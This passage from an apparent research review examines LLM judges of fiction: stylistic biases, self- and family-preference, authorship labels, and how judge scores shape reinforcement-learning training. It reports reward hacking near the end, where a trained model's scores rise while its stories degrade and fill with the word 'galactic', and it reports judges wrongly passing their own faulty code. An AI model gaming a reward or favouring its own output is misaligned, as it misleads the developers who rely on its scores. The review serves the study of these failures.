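Moëll's finding that structure matters most is about sentence structure. The complaint about machine fiction concerns its stories, which follow a single plot line, spell out their meaning and tie everything up. Nobody has had a judge score the same story with and without a subplot, or with and without its loose ends.

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Style over Story*, studied the related question of what models choose when they plan a story. They wrote 200 possible requirements of 15 to 20 words, 50 each about events, characters, setting and style. Six models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Qwen, had to pick 20 and justify their choices. The researchers hid the category names, shuffled the list each time, and repeated the main version of the task 2,880 times.

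The models picked style requirements 1.78 times as often as requirements about events. They picked setting requirements 1.28 times as often as event requirements, and character requirements about as often. A typical set of 20 requirements included about seven on style and about four on events. Within style, the models most often chose requirements about tone and mood, and seldom chose requirements to write like a particular author. Telling the models to aim for quality or for creativity changed how often they picked requirements about events, characters and settings, but hardly changed how often they picked style requirements.

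GPT-4.1, the model with the strongest leaning toward style, seems to associate style with quality more than with ease. Jung and colleagues asked it to choose the requirements that would be easiest to carry out and, separately, those that would most improve the story. It chose style 11% less often when asked about ease. A judge that also associates style with quality might excuse a weak plot if the prose has the right mood. Jung and colleagues raise the possibility that such preferences bias judges, but they did not ask any model to score a story.

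When models selected requirements from a list, they chose ones for events told out of order 1.85 times as often as chance would predict, which gives little support to the idea that they prefer tidy structure. Yet when Russell and colleagues compared finished stories, the machine-written ones moved around in time less than the human ones did. Models' selections are evidently a poor guide to what they write, and may be no better a guide to what they reward.

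Judges' scores give only indirect evidence that they prefer neat plots. Judges in the five-sentence study marked down stories that were unlike the others, but a story with an unusual subject can still have a neat plot. When Li and colleagues had judges compare sections of academic papers, the rubrics rewarded sections that covered everything, which may be a nonfiction counterpart to preferring stories that resolve every plotline. The closest evidence about readers is that the Reddit stories with more votes in LitBench often had an unexpected twist. A story with a twist can still end neatly, so this doesn't show that readers dislike neatness.

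### Stock phrasing

Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison of short excerpts suggested that expert readers dislike clichés and lay readers do not mind them. No one has inserted clichés into a story to see whether a judge's score rises. The nearest evidence is that GPT-4o and o3 did worse than chance at matching experts' rankings of machine drafts and their edited versions. The editors had changed more than stock phrases, and some of the texts were nonfiction, but the two models clearly did not favor the versions with the usual faults removed.

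One possible cause is that judges can't detect the faults. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on news articles and answers to web searches. "Slop" means low-quality, generic machine text. The researchers asked 19 people with experience in writing, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define it, then grouped their answers into seven faults. Professional copy-editors read each text, decided whether it was slop, and highlighted passages with any of the faults.

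GPT-5 did the same task in two ways. In the first, it read the full guide that the editors had used and decided whether each text was slop. The editors labeled about 34% of the texts slop, GPT-5 labeled 8%, and DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini used the label even less often. In the second, GPT-5 read the news articles once for each fault, with instructions to look only for that fault. The table shows how often the editors and GPT-5 found each fault, and how much of GPT-5's highlighted text the editors had also highlighted.

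| Fault | Typical signs | Articles where editors found it | Articles where GPT-5 found it | Share of GPT-5's highlights that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words, little information | 32% | 100% | 26% |
| Relevance | Material that is off the subject | 27% | 91% | 5% |
| Factuality | False or misleading claims | 23% | 73% | 12% |
| Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where one is needed | 14% | 91% | 15% |
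| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 55% | 68% | 25% |
| Coherence | Disorganized, hard to follow | 32% | 82% | 11% |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complicated language | 56% | 77% | 15% |

GPT-5 passed nearly every article when asked a general question, but when asked about one fault, it found that fault in most articles, usually in different places from the editors. For each fault, it caught only 2% to 8% of the text the editors had highlighted. Structure and density, the faults closest to stock phrasing and padding, were among the easiest for it to locate. It mentioned stock transitional phrases in its explanations, so it could name the problem when asked to look for it.

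These figures have several limitations. The percentages suggest a sample of only about 22 articles. Shaib and colleagues also report that GPT-5 and the editors largely agreed about which articles contained faults, with each marking about 80% of the articles. That conflicts with the table, in which GPT-5 found low density in every article, and chance alone would produce most of that agreement. The editors hardly agreed with one another about which texts were slop overall (kappa between −0.12 and 0.11), so no judge could have matched them closely on that question. They agreed much better about which passages were bad.

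Still, the difference between GPT-5's two sets of answers matters for judging fiction, because a model that can point out clichés when asked won't necessarily lower its score for a story full of them. Researchers who want judges to penalize a fault often name it in the instructions. *Frankentext* (2025) instructed Claude to penalize "neat, overly structured, or cinematic arcs" and "polished, ornamental, or overly literary prose". A rubric in *POLARIS* (2026) deducts points for piled-up metaphors even when each one is well made. These judges might be harsher on machine-like prose, but their scores don't show whether they would have penalized it without the instructions. An overly specific instruction can also make a judge find a fault too often. GPT-5 found low density in all the articles when editors found it in a third, and a judge looking for ornament may find it in any sentence with a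 simile.

Shaib and colleagues tested the writing reward model that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had trained on edited paragraphs. Its scores correlated only weakly with the editors' slop labels (0.25 for news and 0.15 for web answers), though the labels were unreliable, which limits how high the correlation could be. The scores correlated better with the number of passages the editors highlighted (0.48 for news and 0.19 for web answers). The model apparently detects when faults accumulate in longer articles, where editors had more to mark. Reward models in general may instead favor some faults. Shaib and colleagues cite research by Anirudh Bharadwaj and others, who found that such models give too much weight to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

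### Uplifting endings

The evidence that judges like uplifting endings is the weakest of the four, because no one has given a judge the same story with a happy and an unhappy ending. When the models in Jung and colleagues' experiment planned stories, they chose positive turns of events about twice as often as chance. This suggests a preference for hopeful plots, but the models were planning stories rather than judging them, and a turn of events can come anywhere in a story.

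The other evidence concerns emotion in general. In *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for measurable features that could predict creativity scores. They used 997 human-written stories from an earlier experiment that had the same kind of three-word task as the five-sentence study. Four people had rated every story from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote 1,071 stories for the same prompts, then rated both the human stories and their own.

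The researchers turned each story into a network of words. Their program linked two words if they were close together in the grammar of a sentence, then joined the networks of all the sentences. In "Peter, despite the price, loves cheese", it would link "Peter" to "loves" even though other words separate them. The researchers then calculated, among other things, the average number of links needed to get from one word to another, and how often two words linked to a third are also linked to each other. A second program measured eight emotions, such as joy, trust and fear, by checking whether words associated with them appeared more often than in a random selection.

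A machine-learning classifier used these features and the story's length to predict whether a rating was low, medium or high. Length was the best predictor of people's ratings, followed by network features. When GPT-3.5 rated human stories, network features mattered most. When it rated its own stories, emotions such as joy and anger became more important. Joy was among the strongest predictors of Sonnet's ratings of both human stories and its own. GPT-3.5's stories contained more joy and trust than the human ones, which contained more fear and disgust. Sonnet's stories were no more joyful than the human ones and had more anger and fear.

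The feature ranking shows how strongly each feature influences the classifier's prediction, but not whether more of it raises the score. Joy could be a strong predictor because joyful stories did badly, so the ranking doesn't establish that judges reward cheerful stories.

The second problem is that each story appeared in the data four times, once for each rating, and Sonnet's four ratings of a story were nearly identical. If the researchers split the ratings at random into training and test sets, as their description suggests, the classifier was probably trained on most of the test stories and could have memorized their scores. This may be why it predicted Sonnet's ratings of its own stories with 99.6% accuracy. Logistic regression, a simpler method that is less able to memorize, reached 85.7%. By the published counts, about 85.7% of those ratings were high, so always guessing "high" would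 have done about as well. The features may therefore reveal very little about what Sonnet rewards.

The comparisons of ratings don't depend on the classifier. GPT-3.5 rated its own stories much higher than the human ones and gave none of them a 1 or a 2, while Sonnet favored its own stories more mildly. People didn't rate the machine stories, so it's unclear whether the higher scores were deserved. On the human stories, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.40, and the newer Sonnet's at only 0.16. Sonnet rated about 60% of the human stories as highly creative, which left less room to distinguish between them.

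There is equally little evidence about readers. The people who rated the human stories also seem to have responded to emotion, since trust and fear helped predict their scores. But the program measured emotion across each whole story of four to six sentences, so it could not distinguish a sad story with a hopeful last line from a cheerful one that ends badly.

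## Whether judges respond to authorship, familiarity or quality

A judge's score may depend on the judge's relation to a story, for instance whether the judge or a similar model wrote it, as well as on features of the story such as ornate wording or a joyful plot. Researchers have three main explanations for why judges favor some texts over others.

Under the self-recognition explanation, a judge recognizes its own output and favors it. This would produce self-preference, a tendency to score its own output above comparable output from others. Family preference is the same tendency toward output from models of the same developer or lineage. Under the familiarity explanation, the judge favors text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to it. Under the quality explanation, the favored text is better, so a fair judge would choose it too. In fiction, "better" has to mean that blind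 readers prefer it, and that may depend on which readers are asked.

The table shows which of two stories a judge would choose under each explanation when the judge doesn't know who wrote them and readers rate them equally good.

| Pair of stories | Self-recognition | Familiarity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by the judge, one by an unrelated model | Its own | The more predictable one, usually its own | No preference |
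| One by an unrelated model, one by a person | No preference | The more predictable one | No preference |
| A less predictable one by the judge, a highly predictable one by a person | Its own | The person's | No preference |

### The first evidence, from chat answers

The self-recognition explanation comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They found that the better a judge could identify its own text, the more strongly it favored that text. But they did not compare the judges with human raters, so the judges may have been right to prefer their own work.

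Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added that comparison and proposed the familiarity explanation. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 chat questions. Each question has answers from two models and a person's vote on which is better. Eight of the models acted as judges. For each judge, the researchers took the pairs that included one of its own answers and calculated

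bias = P(judge agrees with voter, when the voter chose the judge's answer) − P(judge agrees with voter, when the voter chose the other answer)

A judge with no self-preference should score about 0, and one that always chooses its own answer scores 1. GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.520. It agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes for its own answer (94.5%) but only 118 of the 278 votes for the other model's answer (42.5%), and the score is the difference between those two rates. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects. The voter preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

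This measure can make an unbiased judge look biased because it treats every vote as correct. Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs, that voters pick the better answer 90% of the time, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Voters then choose GPT-4's answer in 82% of pairs, and the judge agrees with 98.8% of those votes. In the other 18% of pairs, half the votes are mistakes, so the judge agrees with only 50%. The difference between the two rates gives the judge a bias score of 0.49.

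Human voters chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of its pairs, so the quality of its answers could account for much of its self-preference score. The same effect would give a model with mostly worse answers a negative score, which may be why three of the weaker models seemed to undervalue their own work.

The perplexity test is more convincing because it compares the judges with voters directly. Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers into bins by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. In each bin, they calculated how often the judge chose the first answer and how often voters did. Voters may also prefer predictable answers, perhaps because they are clearer, so a judge is biased to the extent that its choices depend on perplexity more than the voters' do. Four of the six judges tested favored predictable answers more strongly than voters did.

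Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For four of the six judges, the two groups gave similar results when the difference in perplexity was the same. Judges usually assigned lower perplexity to their own answers, so the researchers concluded that self-preference may largely be a preference for familiar text. They suggest that high-perplexity text often comes from subjects that a model rarely saw in training and doesn't fully understand. If they are right, a judge might mark down an unusual story because the judge doesn't understand it well.

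The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest apparent bias, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexity values. They added several of Meta's Llama models, whose choices also depended more on perplexity than the voters' did. But the voters had not rated any answers by the Llama models, so the researchers could not tell whether those models favored their own answers or familiar answers in general.

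### Self-preference among predictable answers

If familiarity fully explains self-preference, a judge should not favor its own answers over others that are equally predictable to it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models from five families, which both wrote and judged the answers. The three benchmarks, none of which included fiction, contained programming problems, prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and medical conversations. The judges decided whether each answer met several separate criteria. A program could check those decisions for the first two benchmarks, but for the medical conversations the researchers used the majority vote of five models.

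They looked at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway. For each judge they calculated

self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes for its own answers / average rate for answers by unrelated models

GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of the tests that its own code had failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code had failed, a ratio of about 20. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and the other judges' ratios on code ranged from 0.83 to 5.97. GPT-5's ratio may be high because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. To check this, the researchers grouped the answers by how difficult they were to judge, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

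Pombal and colleagues then tested the familiarity and self-recognition explanations on the nine judges whose probabilities they could read. For each judge, they sorted all the answers by perplexity and calculated the self-preference ratio within the most predictable quarter. They separately asked the judge whether it had written each answer.

| Material | Ratio in the most predictable quarter | Ratio for its own answers that it recognized | Ratio for its own answers that it did not recognize |
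|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical conversations | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Checkable instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On code, judges still favored their own answers within the quarter where all the answers were fairly predictable, so familiarity does not seem to fully explain the preference. The evidence from the other two benchmarks is weak, with a ratio barely above 1 for the medical conversations and one slightly below 1 for the checkable instructions, which could be chance. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers for a reliable comparison. A quarter is also a broad group, so the judge's own answers may still have been the most predictable ones in it.

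The results for self-recognition are similar. On code, judges were lenient with answers they recognized as their own and slightly harsh with the rest. But the researchers did not control which answers a judge recognized, so a judge might claim an answer because it looks correct or familiar, and then pass it for the same reason. The ratio on code also varied with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer answers are harder to evaluate.

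### Judges that never score themselves

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied family preference on general chat prompts. No judge scored its own answers, so none could favor text it had written. The study used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts in total.

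Comparing how a judge treats its relatives with how it treats other models confuses family preference with answer quality. By this measure, Qwen's judge appeared strongly biased, with a gap of 16 percentage points, and Yi's appeared neutral. But Qwen's answers were the best overall, so even a fair judge would have favored them. The researchers therefore compared different judges on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons with a Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% with the other three judges. Yi's won 49.7% with its own family's judge and 42.1% with the others. All four families did better with a relative as judge, by 6.7 points on average.

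Differences in quality cannot explain this result, because each comparison holds the answers fixed and changes only the judge. The researchers also collected verdicts from people who did not know which models had written the answers. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and controlling for their verdicts barely changed the estimated family preference.

Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, using the answer's first 400 characters. Answers from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. In a regression, having a judge from the same family multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.35. When they controlled for predictability, the multiplier fell to 1.12 and the underlying coefficient fell by 61%. The remaining effect was small but statistically significant.

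This fits the familiarity explanation, but it doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. The researchers warn that coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a variable is added, even without a causal connection. Something else, such as a shared way of organizing answers, could make a relative's answers both more predictable and more appealing. The researchers recommend an experiment that changes how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same.

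Reversing the order of the two answers changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of pairs. The researchers counted these pairs as ties, which probably reduced the measured family preference.

### Better answers and biased judges

Strong models may favor their own answers because those answers are good. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), by Wei-Lin Chen and others, tested this on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to later papers describing the study, stronger models favored their own answers more often, and much of this preference was justified because the answers were better. But judges also tended to favor their own answers when those answers were objectively worse.

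Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers need another standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority verdict of three other language models. It measures self-preference as the share of comparisons in which a judge chose its own answer, minus the share in which the panel chose that judge's answer. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over Llama's 52.3% of the time, while the Llama model chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by this measure Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though it favored them more often than Llama did.

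Smaller judges had much stronger self-preference, with 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same style, one meant to be attractive, before the judge saw them, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Rewriting both in a humorous style lowered a small Qwen model's self-preference from 8.4 points to 5.9. Much of the Llama model's preference therefore depended on wording. This doesn't settle whether the judge recognized its own wording or found it familiar, because rewriting would interfere with both.

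Chen and colleagues also trained a Llama base model and a Qwen base model on the same conversations. Afterward, self-preference was low in both, at 2.1 and 1.1 points. This suggests that models trained on similar material judge one another's text more evenly. Such models might therefore judge one another's fiction fairly but still disadvantage human writers.

If all language models favor a certain kind of prose, the panel does too, so subtracting the panel's verdict from the judge's hides the shared preference. The researchers compared the panel's verdicts with people's on 100 pairs of answers, and the two matched on 74%. A model wrote each answer, so this check couldn't reveal a preference for machine text over human text.

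It is unclear whether stronger judges are less biased. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used two leading models to score answers from 20 models and compared only answers with nearly identical scores. Stronger models often had a larger self-preference. One possible reason these results conflict with Chen and colleagues' is that Chen and colleagues' very small judges were unreliable in general, while Yang and colleagues excluded judges that couldn't recognize obvious differences in quality. Yang and colleagues also reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% by asking judges to compare answers on separate qualities instead of making one overall decision.

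### Judging story plans

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, came closer to fiction by having models judge plans for stories. They reused Jung and colleagues' list of 200 story requirements. Each of ten models chose 20 that would work together in one story, and did this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had chosen each one.

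This design removes differences in wording because every model chose from the same prewritten sentences. Each model still made characteristic choices. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that accounted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, which reduced the average self-preference to 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost every selection similar scores. When they kept all ten judges but allowed self-preference to differ between them, the average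 was not statistically significant. But self-preference varied widely between judges, so some may still overrate or underrate their own selections.

The researchers regard this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But they did not measure perplexity, and the models had not written the sentences. If judges favor predictable wording, the preference should disappear when everyone uses the same wording. The experiment suggests that judges don't automatically favor their own ideas for stories, but it leaves open whether they favor their own prose.

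### What labels change

Judges respond to authorship when told who the author is. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues took pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one by the judge and one by another model. They showed each selection to the judge twice, described once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Selections scored an average of 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when labeled as the judge's own, and actual authorship had no significant effect.

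Six of the ten judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the other. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, though less under its own. When the researchers repeated the test on full-length research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores. Labels like these could matter when a model revises and then scores its own draft, because the instructions may tell it that the draft is its own.

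Labels that name the author can also affect scores through reputation. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier study of blog posts in which the name "Claude" raised scores from several judges and the name "Gemini" lowered them. Claude seemed to favor itself and Gemini to undervalue itself, but both may have been reacting to the same reputations. They also cite *The Silent Judge* (2025), in which judges gave the highest scores to text labeled as an expert's, followed by a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's. The label effects in *The human-authorship halo* are another example.

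A judge can prefer stories labeled as human-written and still prefer machine stories when it sees no labels. The label test changes the stated author of the same text, while the blind test compares different texts with no stated author. In an invented example, a judge gives a machine story 7.5 and a human story 6.5 without labels. The label "human" adds 0.7 points and the label "AI" subtracts 0.7. With correct labels, the human story scores 7.2 and the machine story 6.8. With the labels swapped, the machine story scores 8.2 and the human story 5.8. This judge would seem to favor human writers in a test with correct labels and machines in a blind test.

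Readers can also have both preferences. Sears and Weisberg's participants favored ChatGPT's stories and also favored stories labeled as human-written. Recognizing a machine story may not make a judge mark it down, since the judges in the five-sentence study usually guessed authorship correctly and still favored the machine stories. Those judges were older models that were not used in the label experiments, so a single judge might not show both effects.

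### When another developer's model wrote the story

In Tutone and colleagues' test, the judge, Llama 3.3, preferred machine stories to human ones. Self-recognition can't explain this, because no Meta model wrote any of the stories. For the same reason, family preference is an unlikely cause if "family" means models from the same developer. But models may be more closely related than their names suggest. Pombal and colleagues note that developers often use similar training data or train one model on another's output.

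Familiarity could explain Llama's preference if machine stories are generally more predictable to a language model than human stories. That is plausible, because language models choose likely words when they write. But the perplexity studies in this section compared machine answers only with other machine answers, so they don't show how a judge treats predictable human writing. The perplexity data from Tutone and colleagues, which include human stories, are mixed.

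Quality, as lay readers see it, may account for part of the preference, but not for the judges' larger margin in the five-sentence study.

The evidence about self-preference in fiction is also mixed. GPT-3.5 favored its own stories in Haim and colleagues' study, while GPT-5.6 did not when it followed Li and colleagues' tuned rubrics. Whether a judge favors its own work apparently depends on its instructions as well as on which model it is.

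The cause of the preference affects whether a panel of judges makes scores fairer. Leaving out judges related to the model that wrote the text should reduce self-preference and family preference. In Pombal and colleagues' test on code, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced GPT-5's self-preference ratio from 20.2 to 4.2. But a panel would not remove a preference that all its members share. The same study found that judges from different families often made the same mistakes. If every model finds machine prose more familiar than human prose, adding more models to a panel could make the preference look like a consensus.

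### An experiment on stories

An experiment to separate the three explanations would need stories by people and models, rated by readers as well as judges. Writers and four open models from different developers could write stories for the same premises, at similar lengths. The human stories would have to be unpublished so that no model had seen them in training. Lay readers, expert readers and the four models, acting as judges, would rate every story blind. The researchers would also measure how predictable each story was to each judge. In a separate session, each judge would guess which stories it had written.

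The analysis could estimate each judge's scores as

score = judge's usual score + a × (judge wrote it) + b × perplexity + c × readers' rating + d × (a machine wrote it)

If judges favored their own stories over others that were equally predictable and equally well rated, *a* would be positive, which would support self-recognition. That evidence would be stronger if the effect appeared only in stories that the judge correctly identified as its own. If judges favored familiar text, *b* would be negative, because scores would rise as perplexity fell. If they responded only to quality, only *c* would be clearly different from zero, though this could be true with lay readers' ratings and not with experts'. A positive *d* would mean that judges favor something else about machine stories, perhaps their structure, and that none of the three explanations is sufficient.

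This would still compare stories that differ in many ways, so a predictable story might score higher because it was also clearer. To test familiarity directly, the researchers would have to change how familiar a judge is with a text without changing the text. They could further train two copies of one model, each on the works of a different author, much as Chakrabarty and colleagues trained models to imitate authors. Both copies would then score new stories by both authors.

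Suppose the copy of the judge trained on author A's work gives A's new stories an average of 7.2 and B's an average of 6.4, while the copy trained on B's work gives A's 6.6 and B's 6.9. Each author scores higher with the copy trained on their work, A by 0.6 points and B by 0.5. Quality can't explain these differences, because both copies scored the same stories, and authorship can't either, because neither copy wrote them. Familiarity would be the most likely explanation, although some of the gain might come from understanding the author better, as a devoted reader does.

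## What happens to prose trained on a judge's scores

Developers also use judges' scores to train the models that write stories. A judge's preference that is too small to matter in a ranking can then change how a model writes.

### From a score to a change in style

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning, and it repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several stories for the same prompt, choosing its words partly at random so that the stories differ.
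2. The judge scores each story.
3. A program subtracts the group's average score from each story's score. The result is the story's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the wording of stories with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and the wording of stories with a negative advantage becomes less likely.
5. The updated model writes stories for new prompts, and the cycle starts again.

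Suppose a judge slightly favors ornate prose. The model writes three plain stories, which score 6.8, 7.0 and 7.2, and an ornate one, which scores 7.4. The average is 7.1, so the advantages (each score minus the average) are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The update favors the ornate story most, although it scored only 0.2 points above the best plain story.

Now suppose that one story in ten is ornate at first, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that each round multiplies those odds by 1.2:

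odds of an ornate story after n rounds = (1/9) × 1.2ⁿ

The judge's preference stays the same throughout, but the share of ornate stories rises from 10% to 41% after ten rounds, 81% after 20 and 96% after 30. Once nearly every story is ornate, the judge compares ornate stories with even more ornate ones, so the prose can keep getting more ornate. Real training is less regular than this, but a small, consistent preference can add up in the same way.

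Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version of the method, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.22, so the ornate story's advantage becomes 1.34. It would also be 1.34 if all the gaps between scores were ten times as wide. A slight preference can therefore influence training as strongly as a large difference in quality. But if the judge gives every story the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so a ceiling effect can stall training.

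Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises but the quality of its writing stays the same or falls.

### Purple prose and a penalty for it

*POLARIS*, which shares some authors with StoryScope, used this method to train a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write longer stories. The researchers worked backward from 1,388 published short stories to prompts that might have produced them. The model wrote five stories for each prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash scored them. The training took about 48 hours and cost just under $500.

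The judge followed a rubric with six qualities, worth up to 100 points in total, and ten faults, which could cost up to 151. It could also add or deduct up to 8 points for anything the rubric missed:

story score = qualities − faults + bonus − extra penalty

A program divided this score by 108, the highest possible, and adjusted it for repetition, wrong length and nearly empty output. For example, a story of the right length with 80 points for qualities, 20 for faults and a bonus of 2 scores 62, or 0.57 after the division. If the story is slightly repetitive (a measure of 0.08), the program cuts the result by 10% and then subtracts 0.12, leaving a reward of about 0.40. Apart from these adjustments for repetition and length, the reward depended on the judge.

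The researchers added the penalty for overwrought language after finding that models trained to score well on the six qualities consistently wrote purple prose. The wording of the published rubric may be a reason. The highest marks for scenes require sensory detail "layered across multiple senses", and those for voice require a memorable style. A model can work toward both by adding more imagery.

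The penalty did not remove the habit. The table lists the scores GPT-5.4 gave stories for faults under a separate set of criteria, from 0 (absent) to 20 (severe).

| Fault | Before training | After training | GPT-5.4's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak dialogue | 11.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Amateurish writing | 11.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Unsurprising or uncreative | 8.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Telling instead of showing | 13.9 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
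| Purple prose | 15.5 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| Forced poetry or metaphor | 17.4 | 16.3 | 8.4 |

Training roughly halved the first three faults but hardly changed the last two. The researchers suggest that overwrought prose may come from the original model's stylistic habits, which brief training can't easily change. The model's prose was already very ornate, so the judge did not create the style. The researchers left separate tests of each part of their method to future work, so it is unclear how much worse the prose would have been without the penalty. GPT-5.4 may also be a lenient judge of ornament, since it was among the models that gave high scores to Heilig's near-nonsense.

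Penalizing ornament too heavily can be just as misleading. The official formula for these criteria gives forced poetry five times the weight of any other item. A version of the model trained only to imitate the human stories produced writing with little plot, character or coherence. The official formula gave this version 41.9 out of 100 and the original model 32.2, because dull prose contains few forced metaphors. With equal weights, the imitating version scored 26.0 and the original model 42.6. A model trained on the official formula might learn to write flat, empty prose.

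### Human stories as references

In *POLARIS*, each group of five machine stories also included the published human story behind the prompt, which the judge scored in the same way. If it scored above the machine stories' average, the update made the human story's wording more likely, at up to 0.4 times the usual strength. The researchers wanted a high-scoring example in every group because the model's own stories can come to score so similarly that learning slows.

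This works only if the judge scores human stories higher than the model's. If it scored them lower, the same formula would give the human story a negative advantage and push the model away from human writing. Here the human stories typically scored higher than the small model's, at least at first. In the final evaluation, GPT-5.4 gave the human stories 68.7, the trained model's 52.1, the original model's 18.5 and its own 72.4.

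The model trained with the human references scored slightly higher overall than the one trained without them (52.1 and 49.7). The gap was wider for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words (44.1 and 37.7), which were much longer than any in the training data. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

### What readers made of the trained model

Two expert readers with experience in copyediting or freelance writing scored three texts for each of 20 prompts, without knowing which model had written them. One text was by the trained model, one by the original, and one by Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times the size of the other two. The prompts came from two writing benchmarks and included some nonfiction, such as a wedding speech.

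The readers preferred the model trained on a judge's scores to the original in 67.5% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Against the larger model, the figure was 51.2%, effectively a draw.

The gain was smaller than a judge's verdicts implied, however. Gemini 3 Flash also compared the models' texts in pairs on one of the two benchmarks, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. The trained model's rating was 1658, the original's 1343 and the larger model's 1494. For a difference of d points between two ratings, the expected win rate is

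1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Based on the judge's ratings, the trained model should win about 86% of comparisons with the original and 72% of those with the larger model. Readers preferred it in only 72% and 52%, even with ties excluded. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the ratings combine verdicts on separate qualities and the readers also scored texts from the second benchmark. Both the judge and the readers found that the model had improved, but the judge's estimate of the improvement was larger.

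The size of the overestimate depended on the judge. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5, from a different developer, compare texts by five of the models. Based on its ratings, the trained model would win about 61% of comparisons with the larger Qwen model and 80% with the original. Based on Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of the same five models, it would win 70% and 86%. Claude's figures are closer to the readers' but still higher. *POLARIS* acknowledges that judges may share blind spots, such as preferences in prose style.

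The readers' comments suggest that ornate language was one cause of the difference. They praised the trained model's voice and ambition but found its language heavy, full of jargon and sometimes hard to follow. One ghost story began by explaining that people used to measure rooms in square footage and now measure them in latency. The automatic judge gave it 83 out of 100. One reader gave it 4 out of 5, and the other gave it 1 and called it "just bizarre".

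### Penalties written during training

The StoryScope researchers had to notice purple prose before they could penalize it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for such faults during training. In their fiction experiment, they trained a larger Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on scores from the LitBench reward model, which had learned from Reddit users' votes on human-written stories. At each step, the Qwen3.5 model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts.

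Training at first used only the reward model's scores. Those scores kept rising, but the stories' scores on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model also wrote out its reasoning before each story, and the reward model never scored this reasoning. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

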